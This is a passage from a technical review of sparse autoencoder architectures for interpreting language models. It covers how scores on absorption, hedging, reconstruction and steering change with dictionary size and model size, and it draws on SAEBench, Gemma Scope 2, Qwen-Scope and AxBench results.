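The absorption result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a deletion budget and its measure doesn't penalise splitting. The worse score in a wide dictionary therefore means that a larger share of "starts with S" ends up in latents for other things.

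### Undertraining, and dictionaries of up to a million latents

Wide dictionaries may need more than the benchmark's 500 million training tokens. Gao and colleagues' scaling law for TopK implies that a dictionary 16 times as wide needs five to six times as many tokens to converge. Karvonen and colleagues themselves say that longer training may be worthwhile for larger dictionaries.

Three results suggest that short training is not the main reason for the falling scores. The most important comes from the Gemma Scope SAEs, which trained on 8 to 32 times as many tokens as the benchmark's own SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues tested these at four sizes from 16,000 to about a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability again improved with size, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. (Unlearning depended more on the layer. At the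 last layer tested in each model, it was near zero at every size.)

More training can also lower SCR. When Chanin followed two BatchTopK SAEs through training, their SCR scores with 10 deletions fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. If wide SAEs are undertrained, this effect would raise their scores. A falling SCR score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has become worse.

The third result compares methods at a single dictionary size. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to BatchTopK training that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept. In their main tests with 65,536 latents, Matryoshka had the least absorption and splitting but was the only method to lose reconstruction quality. Their method came second on both absorption and splitting. When they doubled the training data from 500 million to a billion tokens, it was still the best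 or close to it on these measures.

Gemma Scope SAEs all use JumpReLU, so they show how one architecture's scores change as the dictionary grows to a million latents, but not whether Matryoshka SAEs would still lead at that size.

### Reconstruction at three sizes

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-evaluation of SAEBench's ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs at all three dictionary sizes. The table gives reconstruction error, with the actual L0 in brackets, for SAEs with a target L0 of 40 on Pythia-160M and 80 on Gemma-2-2B. The two models' errors are on different scales, so they are comparable only within each model.

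| Model | Architecture | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 3.68 (44) | 3.07 (55) | 2.68 (59) |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 2.62 (38) | 2.30 (38) | 2.15 (36) |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 2.50 (40) | 2.08 (40) | 1.82 (40) |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 2.547 (85) | 2.006 (111) | 1.664 (127) |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 2.004 (84) | 1.634 (86) | 1.418 (86) |
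| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 2.067 (80) | 1.664 (80) | 1.416 (80) |

(The paper's setup section mentions only the smallest Gemma size as released, which conflicts with its own results.)

ReLU ranks last at every dictionary size, and its gap to TopK widens as the dictionary grows. On Pythia, its error is about 47% higher than TopK's at every size, but its L0 rises from 44 to 59 while TopK's stays at 40, so the gap at equal L0 would have grown. On Gemma, interpolating TopK's error to ReLU's L0 gives gaps of about 25%, 30% and 33% for successively larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found the same trend on GPT-2 small.

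SAEBench's main text describes Matryoshka as the only architecture that gets better at separating concepts as its dictionary grows, but an appendix chart shows ReLU's SCR scores also rising between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The drift in L0 may explain some of ReLU's gain, since the larger dictionary has more active latents. Even with the gain, ReLU ranks last on SCR.

JumpReLU's gap to TopK also widens on Pythia, from 5% to 18%, and most of this seems to come from dead latents. Only 27% of the largest JumpReLU SAE's 65,536 latents, or about 17,700, fired at least once in about 4 million tokens of test text, compared with 88% of TopK's. The TopK SAE one size down, with 16,384 latents, had nearly as many live latents (about 16,200) and a similar error, 2.08 compared with JumpReLU's 2.15.

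The order does reverse in some other results. At a target L0 of 160 on Pythia, the smallest JumpReLU SAE raised the model's loss by 0.116 and the smallest TopK SAE by 0.125. At the largest size, the increases were 0.120 for JumpReLU and 0.071 for TopK. The largest JumpReLU SAE had an actual L0 of only 125, but interpolating to 160 still gives a loss increase of about 0.09 to 0.10. Only 17.5% of that SAE's latents were alive.

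Another reversal, at an L0 of about 640, matters less. JumpReLU's reconstruction error went from slightly below TopK's to well above it, but the largest JumpReLU SAE had only about 1,100 live latents. It was hardly sparse, since it used more than half of them on a typical token.

On Gemma, JumpReLU and TopK perform so similarly that small differences in L0 affect the comparison. After a rough correction for these differences, the JumpReLU SAE in the table has about 2% less error than TopK at the smallest dictionary size, about the same error at the middle size, and 2% to 4% more at the largest. At a target L0 of 320, JumpReLU stays ahead, but its corrected lead shrinks from 6–8% to about 1% as the dictionary grows. A researcher comparing the two at 4,096 latents would have ranked JumpReLU first, while SAEBench ranks TopK first at 65,000.

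With one SAE per setting, leads of 2% could be noise. The reversal may also depend on the short training, since JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK in the JumpReLU paper's much longer runs.

### Whether a small gain persists

Yin and colleagues' own architecture is a useful test of small gains. It replaces the fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which all latents share. They fine-tune an existing SAE on 20.5 million tokens while keeping its L0 nearly constant.

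The improvement over ReLU is large and persists as the dictionary grows. On Pythia, at a target L0 of 40, the new activation function reduced the error by 25%, 26% and 30% at the three dictionary sizes. In a control on the smallest dictionary, extra training with the activation function frozen produced little similar improvement, so the extra training was not the main cause.

The improvement over JumpReLU on Gemma doesn't hold with the larger dictionary. With 16,384 latents, the new function lowered the error of five out of six JumpReLU SAEs and left the sixth unchanged. With 65,536, it raised the error of five and left one unchanged. All these changes were below 1%. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning three times for one of the 16,384-latent SAEs, the error had a standard deviation of 0.007, larger than any of the improvements at that size. These results suggest that the two architectures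 have no measurable difference, rather than that the effect really reverses.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Even if absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, a smaller dictionary can have an opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how, when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature also includes part of the other.

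The earlier example of mammals and pigs shows why. Take 100 mentions of mammals, of which 80 produce only the "mammal" direction *m* and 20 are of pigs and produce *m* + *p*. The SAE has a single latent. Let its direction be $\cos\theta\, m + \sin\theta\, p$, and let it fire with the strength that gives the best reconstruction. The total error is

$$80\sin^2\theta + 20(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A pure "mammal" latent has θ = 0 and an error of 20. The error is lowest, at 15.3, when tan 2θ = 1/2, which makes θ about 13 degrees. The best latent for reconstruction therefore contains about 0.24 units of "pig" for each unit of "mammal". When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with the same proportions, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent.

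A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because pigs are always mammals and the "pig" component therefore never makes the latent fire on an extra token. Hedging can also happen without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature. If they tend to occur together without one implying the other, a strong enough penalty can prevent hedging, because the mixed latent would fire more often.

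Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss, unlike absorption, and occurs when one of the features has no latent. It distorts both the encoder and the decoder of the remaining latent, whereas absorption leaves the parent's direction intact.

Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in real SAEs. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, then trained a copy without the added latents on the same tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of what the new latents represent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

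A single latent added to one SAE came to fire on CSS scripts in web pages. The old latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which often appears in links to such scripts.

In Gemma-2-2B dictionaries ranging from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero. SAEBench's smallest dictionaries therefore have little absorption but substantial hedging, so they should not serve as an undistorted baseline for the larger ones.

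### The small inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge as other narrow SAEs do. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

This may partly explain why Matryoshka improves with size, since growing the dictionary also widens its inner levels. The smallest inner level in Bussmann and colleagues' 65,536-latent SAE has 2,048 latents, or 1/32 of the dictionary. With the same proportions, the smallest inner level of a 4,096-latent dictionary would have 128 latents, and hedging is much worse at that width. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

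Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. They used a dictionary of 32,768 latents with inner levels of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward. A multiplier of 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives a BatchTopK SAE. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest level has a weight of about 0.32.

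Across ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on TPP, splitting and sparse probing, and still scored well on absorption. SCR scores were better at higher multipliers, and the researchers could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving smaller levels less weight, which improved the model's predictions but worsened absorption and SCR. Their smallest levels were much larger than 128 latents, so they probably had less hedging to correct. The best weighting may therefore depend on the sizes of the inner levels, and Chanin and colleagues tested only one set of sizes on a real model.

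## What changes when the language model grows

Matryoshka's lead on SCR widens as the dictionary grows, but it also depends on the language model. Karvonen and colleagues found the lead on Gemma-2-2B, which has over 2 billion parameters, but not on Pythia-160M, which has 160 million.

TPP, sparse probing and absorption also showed substantially different patterns on the two models, while reconstruction trends agreed. The Pythia scores appear only as charts, with no rank correlation or other measure of how much the rankings differ.

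Even on reconstruction, the results agree only approximately across models. In Yin and colleagues' re-evaluation, TopK clearly led JumpReLU on Pythia but was nearly level with it on Gemma.

### Weak concepts in small models

Karvonen and colleagues think the small model is the cause. Their tests rely on a model clearly representing spelling, professions and demographic traits, and smaller models probably represent these more weakly. They add that the measures may therefore depend on model size.

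When a model represents a concept weakly, noise in SCR scores could hide real differences between the architectures being ranked. Suppose that on a large model a biased classifier has 65% accuracy and an unbiased one has 95%. Deleting latents can then gain up to 30 percentage points, so a chance fluctuation of one point moves the score by about 0.03. If the biased classifier also has 65% accuracy on a small model but the unbiased one reaches only 75%, the possible gain is 10 points, and the same fluctuation moves the score by 0.1.

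The absorption test has a different weakness because it uses only words whose first letter a classifier can read from the model's activations. A model that represents spelling poorly is therefore tested on fewer words, and probably easier ones.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by comparing how well classifiers detect professions from each model's raw activations. The results would need to be interpreted with care, because a classifier can do well even on an untrained model. In SAEBench's test on Pythia-1B, classifiers were 94% accurate on the trained model's activations and 84% accurate on those of a copy with random weights.

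### Other differences between the two models

Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B differ in developer and training data as well as size. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Gemma on about 2 trillion, so Pythia may represent professions weakly because it had less training rather than because it has fewer parameters. The SAEs for both models were trained on the Pile, which is also Pythia's training data but not Gemma's.

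The layers also differ. SAEBench uses layer 8 of Pythia's 12 and layer 12 of Gemma's 26, so the Pythia SAEs are proportionally later in the model. This could matter a good deal, because when Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope's SAEs, scores varied substantially between layers of the same model, and sparse probing improved at later layers.

Finally, a dictionary of the same size is larger relative to the width of the small model's residual stream. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 85 latents for each dimension of Pythia's residual stream and about 28 for each dimension of Gemma's.

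Running the benchmark on several Pythia models would remove most of these differences. The family ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all its models were trained on the same text in the same order.

If the small Pythia model lacks the concepts, its SCR scores are weak evidence about Matryoshka, and researchers should not rank architectures on such models with these measures. If it does represent them, Matryoshka's advantage depends on the language model and might shrink or grow again on models larger than Gemma-2-2B.

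SAEBench's comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B is cleaner, since both models belong to one family and the tested layers sit at similar relative depths. Widening the dictionary had much the same effects in both models. But all of these SAEs use JumpReLU, so the comparison cannot show whether architectures rank the same way in both.

### Gemma Scope 2: one recipe from 270M to 27B

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released the suite in December 2025. It covers every layer of every model, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents at four depths.

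The SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function with three changes to the loss. One is a rescaled version of the JumpReLU paper's quadratic penalty, which trains each SAE toward a chosen L0:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{target}}\big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^{target}\big)^2$$

The slope of this penalty is $4\lambda(L_0/L_0^{target} - 1)$. With a target of 100, the slope is 2λ when L0 is 150, which pushes L0 down, and −0.4λ when L0 is 90, which pushes it up. An ordinary count penalty has a slope of λ at every L0 and always pushes it down, so the final L0 depends on the model and layer.

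A second penalty targets latents that fire too often. The third change is a version of the Matryoshka loss.

McDougall and colleagues rescaled the activations to a mean square of 1 so that they could use one learning rate (0.00007) and one window width for training the thresholds (ε = 0.001) throughout. Both values match those in the original JumpReLU paper.

| Choice | Reason or evidence | Results shown by model size |
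|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | Earlier work found a slight Pareto improvement | No comparison with other architectures |
| Quadratic penalty | It keeps L0 near a target | No comparison with other penalties |
| Frequency penalty | An aggressive version eliminates latents that fire on over 10% of tokens | Firing frequencies for several sizes |
| Matryoshka loss | Earlier work found less absorption | Firing frequencies by latent position, 1B only |
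| Shared training settings | Rescaling helps settings carry over between layers and sites | No comparison of settings |

McDougall and colleagues make the same case for JumpReLU as the first Gemma Scope paper, and the main comparison behind it used Gemma 2 9B. Since then, SAEBench has ranked JumpReLU below TopK and BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B at low L0. McDougall and colleagues cite neither SAEBench nor the paper that introduced BatchTopK.

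The frequency penalty may also weaken that case, since JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs may depend on very frequent latents. McDougall and colleagues do not report frontiers both with and without the penalty.

For the Matryoshka loss, they show that latents early in the order fire more often, as expected from the method. They report no absorption scores, and they list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. They also don't give the sizes of the inner levels, which affect hedging.

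Most of the evaluation covers only the 1B model. The text describes a frontier for the middle of each Gemma model, but the published chart shows only the 1B. On that model, increasing SAE width or L0 improves reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability. The interpretability scores at four layers also come from the 1B, and they are slightly lower for frequent latents.

The suite contains no rival architectures at 27B or any other size. McDougall and colleagues experimented with BatchTopK but report no comparison of quality. They value it for speed, because the number of active latents is known in advance, which suits Google's chips. For models that span several layers, they typically train with BatchTopK and convert the result to JumpReLU. They write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

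Gemma Scope 2 therefore shows that researchers can apply one recipe across a hundredfold range of model sizes, but not that this recipe is the best choice at any of them. The suite also includes SAEs trained with different random seeds at the four depths, for one combination of width and L0. Others could use these to measure how much retraining alone changes a score at each model size.

### The choices behind other large suites

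Other teams have chosen TopK for large public suites. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite for Llama-3.1-8B, follows Gao and colleagues in choosing TopK, citing its better sparsity–fidelity frontier and results on newer measures. Gao and colleagues ran their main comparison of architectures on GPT-2 small, so much of the evidence for using TopK on this 8-billion-parameter model comes from a model about 65 times smaller.

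*Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) also uses TopK. It covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud, the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of the models' own pretraining data, a sample meant to give broad coverage, meaningful features and stable training.

A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presented JumpReLU SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B.

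| Suite | Language models | Architecture | SAE training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU with Matryoshka loss | Google's own |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | TopK | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu |

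Two teams used different SAE architectures on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Their SAEs are not directly comparable, because one team used the base models and the other the chat versions, and the training text also differed.

The architecture labels can also be misleading. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) explains that the Llama Scope SAEs are trained with TopK but use JumpReLU thresholds at inference. Comparing them with Gemma Scope's SAEs would therefore mean comparing two ways of training the same kind of function.

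The suites also set dictionary size differently. For ordinary (dense) models, *Qwen-Scope* keeps 16 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, so the dictionary grows from about 32,000 latents on the smallest model to 80,000 on the 27B. Gemma Scope 2 offers the same widths for every model. Its smallest dictionary, with 16,384 latents, has about 26 latents per dimension on the 270M model and 3 on the 27B. If scores at a fixed width fall as the Gemma models grow, the cause could be this drop in latents per dimension, which does not occur across the dense Qwen models.

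Differences in preprocessing also make comparison harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, while Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations using an unspecified threshold.

One extreme token can greatly change the fraction of variance an SAE leaves unexplained. Suppose 999 ordinary tokens each contribute 1 unit of variance and 0.3 units of error, while one extreme token contributes 9,001 units of variance and 1 unit of error. The same SAE then leaves about 3% of the variance unexplained with the extreme token and 30% without it.

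Differences in training length matter too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies several SAEBench measures to BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Qwen3-8B. These are the scores of two of its BatchTopK SAEs, each with about 64,000 latents:

| Training data | L0 | Loss recovered | Absorption (lower is better) | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 85.6 | 98.4% | 0.026 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
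| 500 million tokens | 87.2 | 98.9% | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.247 |

With 100 times as much data, reconstruction improved slightly and the other three scores got worse. Chanin also saw SCR fall during training on a smaller model. A large suite may therefore have a low SCR score just because it had more training.

### Findings that repeat across model sizes

Some 2026 studies repeat a result on several model sizes. This is weaker evidence than finding that architectures rank in the same order across those sizes, which requires testing at least two architectures on each model.

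In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a single TopK SAE on activations from different layers. For each token, their method picks the layer whose activation matters most to the model's prediction. On Llama-3.2-1B with 64 active latents, replacing activations with ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while using an ordinary TopK SAE's reconstructions raised it by 0.10.

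It is odd for an approximation to predict better than the original, and the method's use of the actual next token to choose the layer could explain it. But when Zeng and colleagues used the model's top guess instead, the loss still fell by 0.21. They found that the improvement came from tokens the model already predicted correctly, while the loss rose on the others.

They repeated the main result on three more models:

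| Model | Latents | Active latents | Change in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | −1.15 | 133% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | −0.20 | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | −0.29 | 104% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | −0.12 | 107% |

The loss fell on every model, but by less on the larger model in each family. For Llama, however, loss recovered rose from 103% on the 1B model to 107% on the 8B. Together, the change in loss and loss recovered imply that zeroing the activations raised the loss by about 5.6 on the 1B model and only about 1.7 on the 8B, so the 8B's smaller improvement was a larger percentage of that increase.

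Zeng and colleagues tested rival methods only on the 1B model. On the change in loss, ScopeSAE probably still leads on the others, because a rival would also have to beat the original activations, and none did on the 1B. Its other advantages are less certain. On the 1B model, GPT-4o gave ScopeSAE's latents an average interpretability score of 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for TopK's. Without rival scores on the 8B, there is no way to know whether that gap persists. (Steering tests on models of 2, 3 and 9 billion parameters come up in the next section.)

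Karne used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 to study labels, the short descriptions, such as "musical instruments", that language models write for latents. Karne chose latents that had labels describing content and that fired on both a sentence in English and a reworded version in Russian. If such a label is right, the latent should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, so the test can also change the script without changing a word.

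The table gives the share of cases in which the latent failed to fire, about 85% of the way through each model, with labels from Gemini:

| Model | English, reworded | Serbian, average of both scripts | Cyrillic misses relative to Latin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 53.8% | 1.18 times |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 32.6% | 1.33 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.9% | 26.3% | 1.36 times |

The latents missed Serbian far more often than reworded English at all three sizes, and they missed Serbian in Cyrillic more often than in Latin script. The Serbian miss rate was twice as high on the 1B model as on the 27B, so a study of the 1B alone would have found the right direction but the wrong magnitude. The difference between Cyrillic and Latin on the 1B is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.42.

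These SAEs all use the same architecture and 16,384 latents, so the results show that a weakness of the labels persists in larger models, but not whether another architecture would reduce it. Karne did not repeat the label test on Llama-3.1-8B, but ran a related test there with Llama Scope's TopK-trained SAEs, measuring how many active latents two versions of a sentence share. When only the script changed, the average overlap was 0.48, compared with 0.73 on Gemma 3 27B, but the general pattern was the same.

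## Whether better scores mean better steering and probing

Researchers hope to use SAEs to steer a model, by adding a latent's direction to its activations to change what it writes, and to probe it, by detecting a concept from those activations. The usual scores are a reasonable guide for choosing an architecture if the architectures that lead on them also steer and probe better. The broadest steering test covers five architectures on three language models and takes its steering score from an earlier benchmark that compared SAEs with simpler methods.

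### AxBench: SAEs against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labelled latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it.

To steer toward a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they add the latent's direction, multiplied by a strength, while the model answers an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (*C*), whether it still addresses the instruction (*I*) and whether it is fluent (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

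$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0, as when an answer talks about the bridge but ignores the instruction. Instruction-following gets steadily worse as steering gets stronger, so the researchers try 14 strengths for each concept, pick the one that scores best on five instructions, and report its score on five others.

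| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. SAEs averaged about 0.165 on both models, while prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, so the gap between SAEs and prompting was wider on the larger model.

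SAEs also detected concepts poorly. AUC measures detection as the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The labelled latents averaged 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference in means and 0.914 for a classifier that only counts words.

Wu and colleagues then used their training examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAEs' AUC to 0.917, but their steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The latent that best detects a concept often differs from the one that best makes the model write about it, so a detection score is a poor guide to steering even within one SAE. All the SAEs used JumpReLU, so these results can't be used to rank architectures.

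### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor performance on Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual tokens rather than broader ideas. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) blame the choice of latents. They take the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most and check whether amplifying the latent makes the model likely to write any of them.

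One latent in their examples fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it produced "school school school", as if the model were continuing from "primary". Another promotes forms of the word "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

Their output score captures this difference. They amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank *r* in a vocabulary of size |*V*| and probability *p*, they compute

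$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the unmodified model. For a highly ranked token the first factor is close to 1, so the score is close to the token's probability. The "hair" latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. High output scores are mostly in the last third of the model's layers.

Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a given output score:

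| SAE latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection explains only part of the nearly threefold improvement they report. Their rerun without a filter already scored higher than the published figures, a difference they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. At layer 31, that difference makes up about three quarters of the total gain. Compared with the rerun, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

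The filter also drops every concept whose latent fails it, while the published scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for any method. Even so, the filtered SAEs scored about half as high as prompting.

The jump from 0.140 to 0.387 for the same latents is larger than the gap between SAEs and difference in means in the original benchmark. Steering scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking architectures, and a useful comparison has to run all of them through the same pipeline.

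### Ninety SAEs on three models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They trained each architecture at six L0s, from about 50 to 820, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. All 90 SAEs were trained on about 500 million tokens and have 16,384 latents, so the study varies the language model but not the dictionary size.

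Each SAE's interpretability score is SAEBench's measure of how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict when the latent fires, averaged over 100 randomly chosen latents. The SAE's steering score is its AxBench score, using the descriptions of those 100 latents as the concepts.

Over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores is 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. The more interpretable SAE is therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

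Part of this agreement may come from the shared descriptions. A wrong description fails to predict when the latent fires and makes the steering judge look for the wrong concept, so it lowers both scores even if the latent steers well. Noise has the opposite effect. Each steering score depends on 100 latents and five test instructions per latent, and random errors in either score push τ toward zero.

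### Which of the subgroup values are reliable

A correlation across all 90 SAEs could come from differences between models or L0s that affect both scores. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate τ within groups of SAEs that share an architecture, an L0 or a language model.

| Group | SAEs | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.320 | 0.071 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.203 | 0.258 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.425 | 0.016 |
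| ReLU | 18 | 0.360 | 0.039 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.386 | 0.027 |
| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.543 | 0.003 |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.352 | 0.074 |
| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.181 | 0.382 |
| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.181 | 0.367 |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | −0.219 | 0.284 |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | −0.048 | 0.848 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.218 | 0.098 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.458 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.306 | 0.017 |

The paper gives a "95% CI" beside each subgroup value, but these intervals are centred on zero. They show the range in which τ would usually fall by chance, not the uncertainty around the estimate. For a single architecture, that range is about −0.35 to 0.35.

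The values for Gated SAEs and for an L0 of 520 are each well inside their own ranges, so neither is good evidence that more interpretable SAEs steer worse. Six of the 14 values have a p-value below 0.05, but with 14 tests a few could do so by chance. Only the values for Qwen-2.5-3B and for an L0 of 50 have p-values below the threshold corrected for the number of tests (0.05/14, or about 0.0036).

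Gated and JumpReLU differ more clearly from each other than Gated does from zero. By a rough calculation, their values are about 2.6 standard errors apart, though this is the widest gap among the ten possible pairs of architectures. The decline with L0 is more convincing than any single value because τ falls fairly steadily as L0 rises from 50 to 520. Interpretability may therefore be a useful guide to steering in very sparse SAEs but a poor one in denser ones.

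Each architecture group also mixes three language models and six L0s, and each L0 group mixes the three models. If both scores were higher for one model, that would produce a positive τ within these groups too.

Someone choosing an architecture needs a comparison of all five on the same model at the same L0, but none of the values provides one. The L0 groups come closest. Their average τ is 0.165, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.359, so there is little evidence that the more interpretable architecture steers better at a matched L0.

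### Interpretability and the gain from selection

Wang and colleagues also propose their own way of choosing latents. They amplify one latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its next token. In their experiments, the measure is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{steered} + \log p_{original}$$

where each *p* is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, Δ*C* is about −0.59. They keep latents with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, Δ*C* ignores which token becomes more likely.

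| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ*C* | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents roughly doubled the steering score, or more than doubled it, on every model. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents, some very small, and kept the best-steering one for each SAE, which favours lucky subsets. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply 41%, 37% and 13%. Averaging over individual SAEs may explain the difference.

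An SAE's interpretability score did not predict its percentage gain from selection. The correlation was −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067, and none of the 14 subgroup correlations was statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes among the latents that steer best. That conclusion is too strong, because they correlate interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final score. Suppose one SAE starts at 0.12, a more interpretable one starts at 0.18, and selection doubles both scores. The percentage gains are equal, but the more interpretable SAE still steers better, with 0.36 against 0.24. Percentage gains also tend to be larger from a low starting point, which could by itself make the correlation negative.

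### Whether the order of architectures repeats

The study reports steering scores by architecture only in a bar chart for each model and gives no rank correlation between models. It therefore does not establish that the ranking of architectures on Gemma-2-2B holds on Qwen-2.5-3B or Gemma-2-9B.

Wang and colleagues found that selecting by Δ*C* helped all five architectures on all three models, but the gains they describe suggest no fixed order among the architectures. BatchTopK had the most stable gains, and BatchTopK and Gated SAEs often had the largest, especially on the two smaller models. TopK's results were mixed, and no architecture dominated. The gains varied most on Gemma-2-2B, so a comparison on that model alone could be misleading about how much the architecture matters.

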